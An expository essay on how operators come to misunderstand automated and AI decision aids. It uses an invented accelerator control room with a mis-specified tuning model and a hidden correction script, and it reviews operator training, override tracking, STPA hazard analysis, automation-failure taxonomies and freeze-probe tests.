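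A statement of a model's objective should also include what is sacrificed to meet it. Paige, a company that sells AI for pathology, writes in *AI is Not Here to Replace You* that it prioritises sensitivity, the share of cancers its products detect, to miss as few as possible. This is clear and useful, but a product could reach perfect sensitivity by marking every slide as suspicious, so a pathologist also needs to know how often it raises a false alarm.

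Advice on how to use this information also seems to matter. In the trial of Google's assistant, 20 pathologists received written materials and a short weekly reminder. The materials advised them to consider the assistant's answer carefully if they were torn between the two lowest grade groups and the assistant chose the lower one, because pathologists often grade such cases too high. Nine of the 17 who completed the final survey recalled this advice. With the assistant, those nine graded 78% of cases correctly, compared with 72% for the others (p = 0.003). Without it, the groups scored 71% and 69%, so the nine weren't much better pathologists to begin with. Cai and colleagues made this comparison after the fact and warn that it can't establish cause. More attentive people may both remember advice and use an assistant well.

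### Practising on cases where the model is wrong for the operator

An operator can read that the model ignores coil temperatures and still accept a setting that overheats a coil. Her training should include cases where the best setting by the model's objective is wrong by her own. In a simulator, she could look at the readings, choose a setting, and write down which one she expects the model to choose. She would then see the model's choice and how the beam and equipment fare over the simulated week. Her choice and the model's should agree in most cases, because otherwise she could score well by always expecting a conflict.

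Operators should see difficult cases early. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for the most experienced. Long experience of the task was therefore not enough protection, though the comparison doesn't show how much the opening run of correct suggestions contributed to the errors. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, another review, recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, and an independent assessment before the clinician sees the advice.

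Experiments on teaching people when to rely on a model have had mixed results. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), online workers answered questions about text passages with help from an AI. In a teaching phase, they answered selected examples, saw how they and the AI had done, and wrote down a lesson about when to trust it. About half worked out where the AI went wrong, and their performance improved, though they might have done better anyway if they were quicker learners.

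In a later study, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) wrote the lessons for the participants. An algorithm found groups of cases where people relied on an AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group. Participants then looked for traffic lights in blurred road images, with 50 people in each condition. Those who had received the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who hadn't (p = 0.042), and they took less time per image. When the screen also recommended whether to use the AI on each image, accuracy was 79.9%, not significantly better than with no lessons. On multiple-choice questions, the lessons made no difference (74.4% against 75.0%). The researchers suggest that the AI was already so much better than the participants at these questions, and its written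 explanations so informative, that the lessons had little to add.

Both experiments used tasks with a correct answer, but when a model's target doesn't match the operator's objective, agreement with that target is the wrong test of the operator. *Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) addressed this in a randomised online experiment on child maltreatment screening. After practising with AI predictions, novices disagreed with the AI in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers. The novices drew on written case narratives that the model didn't have. This is encouraging, but the experienced workers may share some mistakes, which the novices would then have learned too. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes an effort to involve child welfare workers in designing the training materials, which gives them a say in what counts as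 good judgement.

Researchers have more recently studied what people retain from such practice. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), novices who had AI assistance while learning a cancer diagnosis task were later better at telling correct from incorrect AI advice. When they worked alone, their confidence also matched their accuracy slightly better than that of people trained without AI, by 0.034 on the study's measure (95% confidence interval 0.017 to 0.050).

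*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) found that the best display for training people may not be the best one for helping them make decisions. Participants practised with an AI that was right about 94% of the time. One display showed probabilities that were too cautious for a model that accurate, and people who had seen it gave less extreme and better calibrated judgements once the AI was removed. A laboratory that copies this method should tell trainees that the display understates the model's reliability, or they will enter the control room believing the model is less reliable than it is.

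General lessons about AI are a poor substitute for practice with the actual model. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had people play a language model to teach them how developers train one. The 141 participants scored 55.2 on a scale of self-reported AI literacy, compared with 51.4 for a control group of 133. But someone who understands training in general may still not know what the laboratory trained its tuning model to do.

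### Tracking outcomes and overrides

Once the model is running, the panel should show the real outcome beside the training metric. If intensity rises 4% over a month but the number of protons reaching the experiment stays the same, someone should find out where the extra protons went.

Operators' reasons for overriding the model are just as informative. Suppose they declined 60 proposals in three months. In 30 cases they saw losses rising near the experiment, in 18 the experimenters wanted a steadier beam, and in 12 the operators didn't believe the predicted intensity. The laboratory should connect the missing loss monitor, add beam steadiness to the objective and test the model's accuracy again. From the number of overrides alone, it could have inferred only that operators disliked the model.

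*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* notes that developers tend to discard experts' judgements whenever they have a recorded outcome to train on. It proposes using the decisions on which experts are consistent. Consistent experts can still be wrong, so the laboratory should check overrides before retraining the model on them.

If both settings are safe, accelerator operators can check the model directly by alternating between its choice and their own every ten minutes and comparing the results. A child welfare office can't repeat a case, but it could ask a second worker to review a mix of cases where the screener followed the tool and cases where she overrode it, without revealing which were which. If the office reviewed only the overrides, screeners would learn that agreeing with the tool was safer for them.

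The laboratory also needs to review the objective when the operators' goals change. Suppose maintenance staff have to enter the accelerator tunnel every week during the next run, so radioactivity matters more and the operators' w rises from 2 to 4. Setting C is now the best, but a model with a loss limit of 3 will keep choosing A. With a limit of 1.5, it would choose C. The laboratory would also have to revise the objective statement and the training cases, and treat the reasons for earlier overrides as evidence about the old goal.

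### Disputed goals, late outcomes and unread statements

Operators may disagree about what goal the model should serve. An operator with a w of 0.5 prefers B, and one with a w of 4 prefers C. The average, 2.25, leads to A, which is neither operator's favourite but is within 2 units of the favourite for both. This compromise works because the settings are similar. If the disagreement is about what the laboratory is for, managers and experimenters should settle it openly, since otherwise a developer will settle it by choosing a number.

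Some trade-offs shouldn't be settled the same way for everyone. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes some patients who want to avoid a missed diagnosis above almost all else and others who would do much to avoid unnecessary surgery. An ethicist it quotes wants designers to build in enough flexibility to treat both groups fairly. An adjustable threshold makes sense when the consequences fall on the person whose preference sets it. On an accelerator, the radioactivity remains for the next shift, so an operator should be able to adjust w only within a range the laboratory has agreed.

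Real outcomes can also arrive too late to help. A county that replaces its screening model every six months won't have two-year results for the first version until it has replaced the model at least three times. It can use an earlier sign, such as a new report within three months, if old records show that it predicts the later harm. This sign is another proxy, so the county should test it again whenever two-year results come in, and give the model less authority until then.

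Finally, telling people about a model may change nothing. *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* studied physicians' responses to written cases and found that additional information had no significant effect on their confidence in their decisions or on how effective they thought the AI was. Neither measure shows whether they used the advice better. A laboratory could test that by giving operators cases where their goal and the model's objective conflict. But eight of the 17 pathologists in Google's trial didn't mention the most useful advice they were given, despite weekly reminders. Developers should therefore build a known loss into the objective whenever they can. With a loss limit of 3, the model rejects setting B even if the operator on shift has never read the statement.

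## Finding these misunderstandings before and during operation

A laboratory can check its register, panel and model's objective one at a time and still miss problems that arise when they interact. Engineers have traditionally looked for possible causes of accidents by asking which part could break. In the hypothetical accelerator laboratory, the operator could misjudge what the machine was doing even if the tuning model, the beam-centring script and the magnets all worked as intended.

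### STPA and the controller's beliefs

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents in which no component failed. In one, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft ahead and fired a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position.

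System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such accidents in advance. The analyst describes a system as a set of controllers, each of which sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. A controller can be a person, a program or an organisation. It bases its commands on a process model, its picture of the state of the process. A human operator's process model includes her mental model of the automation.

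The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In the invented laboratory, one loss is a damaged magnet, and one hazard is beam loss above 3, the most that operators accept.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who can command what and what feedback each controller gets.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because someone gives it in the wrong situation, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For example, the operator might leave the model in act mode while losses are above 3.
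4. Ask how each unsafe action could come about.

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, sorts the scenarios in STPA's last step by where the problem starts. The operator may receive correct feedback and still decide badly, or the feedback may be wrong or missing. She may decide well, but her command may not reach the magnets as she gave it. Or the command may arrive intact and the beam may still do something else, for instance because a script is moving it.

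To explain a bad decision, the analyst asks what the controller must have believed and how that belief arose. Thomas lists several ways a belief can go wrong, which would look like this in the invented control room:

| Fault in the belief | Example |
|---|---|
| It never changes | The operator returns from leave assuming that the model still asks for approval |
| It changes wrongly | The panel reads "off" while auto-correct holds the magnets |
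| It changes too late | The loss display refreshes every ten minutes, so she sees a rise nine minutes after it began |
| It stops changing too soon | She watches the readings for five minutes after a change, and a coil overheats two hours later |

The same questions work for software. As the Mars Polar Lander descended, the vibration of its unfolding legs made the leg sensors signal a touchdown, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. If an analyst starts from "the computer disables the thrusters while the spacecraft is in the air" and asks what input would lead to that command, they soon arrive at the leg sensors.

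*STPA intro* (Thomas, 2020) applies this reasoning to a pilot who raised the nose at low airspeed seconds before a crash. The pilot believed the automatic throttle would "wake up" and add thrust. Thomas traces this belief to poor feedback, because the pilot had no adequate way to tell whether the throttle would leave its hold mode until it failed to do so. He stresses that this was one action in a complicated accident. Still, an investigator who stopped at "pilot error" would not have identified anything to change in the cockpit.

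### Following each exchange between person and machine

A control structure shows who can command what, but it shows little about the sequence of steps by which a person and a machine make a decision together. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a method that follows this sequence. "Left shifting" means moving tests to an earlier stage of development.

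The analyst draws the person's decision cycle beside the machine's. Each cycle has four stages, observe, orient, decide and act, but the cycles may run at very different speeds. The analyst marks every point where one side passes something to the other and checks each exchange against a general list of failure types. For each type that applies, the analyst writes a description specific to the system, then traces the failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

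Larwood and colleagues offer two lists, which they call lenses. The first compares how the designer meant people to use an output with how they actually use it. People may misuse it, abuse it or stop using it. The second is a set of questions about the machine's output:

- How often is it acceptable?
- Do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern?
- Does the same input always produce the same output?
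- Does a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?
- How does the machine handle and report uncertainty?
- Does performance decline gradually near the edge of the conditions the designers planned for?

Larwood and colleagues work through the example of an airport where an AI system recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. An aircraft asks for an unplanned landing, and both the controller and the AI work out where to fit it in. Larwood and colleagues examine what could go wrong when the controller receives the AI's recommendation. The sequence might keep changing, or the controller might not understand it in time.

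Tracing forward to the consequences, they find that a controller who often gets incomprehensible recommendations may start to ignore them all or accept them without understanding them. Tracing back to possible causes, they find that the data may lie at the edge of the conditions the AI was built for, or that its output may be too sensitive to small changes. They suggest warning the controller when the data approach that edge, training controllers in how far to trust the system, and watching for unusual patterns in which recommendations controllers accept.

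The example illustrates the method but doesn't validate it. It was inspired by a December 2023 incident in which a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft with a fuel emergency sooner. But Larwood and colleagues say they are not describing a real air traffic control system, and they report no trial in which analysts used the method and found faults that others had missed.

In the invented laboratory, the method would probably reveal operators who approve proposals they don't understand. It would be less useful for finding the script, because the analyst can only check exchanges that appear in the drawing, and the script exchanges nothing with the operator. STPA helps slightly more because its prompts include conflicting commands from another controller. Asking who or what else can move each magnet gives the analyst a reason to look beyond the drawing.

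### Classifying automation failures

Researchers disagree about what belongs on a list of failure types. The dispute over the lumberjack effect was partly about whether a stuck valve counts as a failure of automation if the software above it keeps working. Skraaning and Jamieson responded with a taxonomy in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), based partly on three aviation incidents. They wanted experimenters to test people on a wider range of faults, not just on automation that suddenly stops working.

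The taxonomy has three classes. An elementary automation failure is an isolated fault, such as a programming error or a loss of power. A systemic automation failure arises when sensors, equipment and software interact badly. MCAS is an example, because it responded to a false reading as its designers had programmed it to. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) note that a person watching that reading during an otherwise normal climb would have suspected the sensor. The third class, human-automation interaction breakdown, covers designs that don't suit the people using them, for instance because their modes or goals are hidden from operators. Skraaning and Jamieson separately list slips and misconceptions by people and organisations.

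The beam-centring script and a model whose objective the operator can't see both fit the third class. Van Paassen and colleagues' rival scheme describes the problem of the hidden objective more precisely, because one of its four classes includes automation designed for a goal other than the user's. Black-boxing is harder to place in the taxonomy because it involves the operator's training as well as the authority given to the machine.

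Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, objects that the taxonomy's categories overlap. The taxonomy lists an operator's unfamiliarity with automation, due to inadequate training, among the slips and misconceptions. But if a poor interface also kept the operator from learning on the job, the unfamiliarity would be an interaction breakdown too. Chiou would replace the exclusive categories with labels that can apply together, so that everyone responsible for part of a problem has to help solve it.

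Chiou also objects that names influence who gets blamed. After an accident, the term "automation failure" directs attention to the technology, and "human performance challenges" directs it to the operator and her training. Neither term directs attention to an organisation that already knew how badly people monitor steady automation and used it anyway.

Skraaning and Jamieson replied that they had grouped failures by mechanism rather than by effect on operators, so failures in different classes can look alike from the control room. For example, designers usually hide a mode on purpose, while a fault in the logic is unintended. On blame, they pointed out that their list already gave causes such as poor usability, inadequate training and excessive workload for most of the slips and misconceptions, but they reworded some entries anyway. They kept that list separate because a concept of automation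 failure covering every bad outcome would be too broad to test. They also accepted that their taxonomy doesn't rest on evidence that operators respond differently to each class.

This is a reasonable defence of a tool for designing experiments, but a laboratory that wants to fix a problem would do better with Chiou's overlapping labels. The script needs one label for the missing documentation, which the physicist should write, and another for the missing display, which the panel designer should add.

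### An accelerator with all three failures

Skraaning and Jamieson also warn that an older method, failure modes and effects analysis, typically considers only one failure at a time. That would be a serious limitation if the invented laboratory had all three problems at once, having dropped the approval step while the script was still running unrecorded and the model had been trained on intensity alone.

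Suppose the beam runs down the centre of the pipe with an intensity of 104 and a loss of 6. If it ran 2 mm to the right, the intensity would be 103 and the loss 3. The operator subtracts twice the loss from the intensity, so she scores the centred beam 92 and the shifted beam 97.

She notices the losses and moves the beam 2 mm to the right. The script then removes half of the remaining offset every minute. Her panel plots ten-minute averages, and over the first ten minutes the beam averages 0.4 mm off centre. If loss falls linearly with distance, the panel shows it dropping from 6 to 5.4, whereas it would have dropped to 3 if the beam had stayed where she moved it. She concludes that steering hardly helps.

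The script therefore hid the target mismatch, because it undid the one test that would have shown how much loss the model allows to gain a little more intensity. It also hides her decline in skill. When she practises with the model off, the script keeps centring the beam, so her steering looks steadier than it is.

The mismatch in turn keeps her from noticing the script. Like the script, the model steers the beam to the centre, because intensity is highest there, so she naturally blames the model when the beam slides back. The managers see intensity rising, so they also have no reason to ask whether she could still run the machine without the model.

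Dropping approval made the other two failures harder to notice. In advise mode, she would have known that she hadn't approved any change that could have moved the beam back, and she would have looked at the losses before accepting each proposal. After five months of changes she wasn't asked about, another unexplained movement seems normal.

An analyst would probably find the missing approval first, because it is clear from the laboratory's procedures. In the control structure, the model's commands reach the magnets without going through the operator.

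The analyst would find the script next by listing every source that is allowed to command each magnet and comparing the list with the control system's records. The steering magnet should take commands only from the operator and the model, but the records show another command every minute from the physicist's account. To confirm that these commands matter, the analyst pauses the model and asks the operator to move the beam. The beam still slides back, so the model can't be responsible. Before stopping the script, someone has to transfer its stored correction to the operator's setting. In a laboratory that keeps no such records, the unexplained movement may be the only clue.

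The developers could have said on the first day that they had trained the model on intensity, but the analyst couldn't measure the effect while the script was undoing every move. With the script stopped and the model still paused, the operator moves the beam 2 mm to the right. It stays there, and the loss falls to 3. When the analyst restarts the model, it steers the beam back to the centre, and the beam's value to the operator falls from 97 to 92.

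The missing approval came to light first, but the analyst can measure its effect on the operator's skill only last, because every takeover drill before the script stopped had tested the operator and the script together.

The laboratory would have made little progress if it had stopped at the first finding and restored the operator's approval of proposals, because she would have been judging them on a machine that still undid some of her changes. Retraining the model on the old records with a loss term added would also have gone wrong. In those records, the losses barely respond when the operator changes the settings, so the model could have learned that steering has little effect on loss.

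### Measuring what operators understand

Analysis can identify what an operator might misunderstand, but the laboratory has to test her to find out what she does misunderstand. In a freeze-probe test, the tester pauses a simulation at a moment she can't predict, blanks the screens and asks what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. The tester then compares her answers with the logs. With all three failures present, her answers might look like this:

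| Question | Operator's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| What moved the steering magnet in the last minute? | The model | The script |
| Why does the model steer towards the centre? | Losses are lowest there | Intensity is highest there |
| If you move the beam 2 mm to the right, where will it be in five minutes? | 2 mm to the right | 0.06 mm to the right |

The tester can answer the first and last questions from logs. The second also requires the developers' written statement of what they trained the model to do, because logs record the model's actions but not its objective.

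A simulator contains only the functions people built into it. If nobody knows about the script, the simulated beam will stay 2 mm to the right, and the tester will mark the operator's last answer correct. The laboratory should therefore test some predictions on the real accelerator. The operator can write down where she expects the beam to be in five minutes and then look. If an experienced operator is repeatedly wrong about something this simple, a function that neither she nor the tester knows about may be moving the beam.

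Scores can also overstate what the operator knows. Suppose the tester asks 12 times which of the three modes the model is in, and the operator gets eight right. Somebody who knows the mode half the time and guesses otherwise would average the same score, since 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. If the simulated model spends 90% of its time in act mode, the operator could also score about 90% by always answering "act". The tester can prevent this by pausing equally often in each mode.

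Blanking the screens while questioning an operator tests what she remembers, but in the control room she can look things up. Some researchers therefore leave the displays on and time the answers. A slow but correct answer shows that she had to search. Skraaning and Jamieson argue that no measure of situation awareness is validated well enough for process control. They were defending their own questionnaire, but their argument is a good reason to use several measures together.

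The tester should measure takeover time from the start of the fault, because measuring from the alarm leaves out the time during which the operator might have noticed the fault herself. The tester should also record when the operator first takes a correct action and when the beam recovers, because someone who adjusts the wrong magnet within five seconds hasn't taken over.

During normal operation, the laboratory can count overrides for which the operator gives no reason, or gives one that is inconsistent with the logs, such as blaming a faulty power supply that was delivering the current it was set to. An increase after a model update suggests that her understanding of the model is out of date. If the count falls to zero, she may understand the model and agree with it, or she may have stopped checking its proposals. Planting a few wrong proposals and seeing whether she overrides them would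 help distinguish the two.

All these tests can make operators look better than they are. A pause warns the operator that something may be happening, and the questions teach her what to watch. She also expects faults, because they are far more common in a morning of drills than on an ordinary night shift. Some pauses should follow a restart or another unusual event, since stable running can hide a wrong idea of the objective. The answer key can also be wrong. If the tester shares the operator's mistaken belief that the model keeps losses low, he will mark it correct.

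### Does hazard analysis find these faults in AI systems?

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios that the others found and many more, often involving software. They also report that in some comparisons, the analysts didn't know that an accident had already happened, and only STPA identified its cause. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* lists a blind study of this kind on a high-pressure coolant injection system, which supplies emergency cooling in a nuclear plant.

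Blind tests are good evidence because the analysts can't reason backwards from a known accident. But Leveson and Thomas developed the method they are praising, and a longer list of scenarios may just include more that will never happen. Thomas also reports that his newer version of the fourth step has found overlooked scenarios in every case over eight years, including work with Google and Qualcomm. He acknowledges that it takes longer to teach and may or may not take longer to perform.

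The evidence for AI systems is thinner. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to a system that warns of sepsis in premature babies, one that learns to adjust insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They concluded that the steps apply to AI but need adapting to opaque models and complex outputs. Their case studies show that analysts can carry out such an analysis, but the studies were designed to work out how to use STPA on AI, not to test whether it finds more real faults than another method would.

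Rismani and colleagues also chose projects partly because they could work closely with the developers. For the insulin system, the lead author met two researchers monthly for eight months. An analyst whose supplier answers only written questions would probably learn less about what a model's objective leaves out.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* offers prompts that connect features of AI to the ways control can fail. It demonstrates them on one example, an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The prompts cover a simple arrangement during operation and don't yet fully address systems with several AI agents, no single controller or a mixture of human and AI control. The invented accelerator goes beyond that simple arrangement because an operator, a model and a script all steer the same beam.

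A fairer test would plant all three failures in a simulated control room. Separate teams would each use STPA, Larwood and colleagues' method or an ordinary checklist, with the same documents, logs and number of hours. The organisers would count the planted failures each team found and its false alarms. They would have to leave the script out of the documents, because otherwise teams could read about it instead of discovering it.
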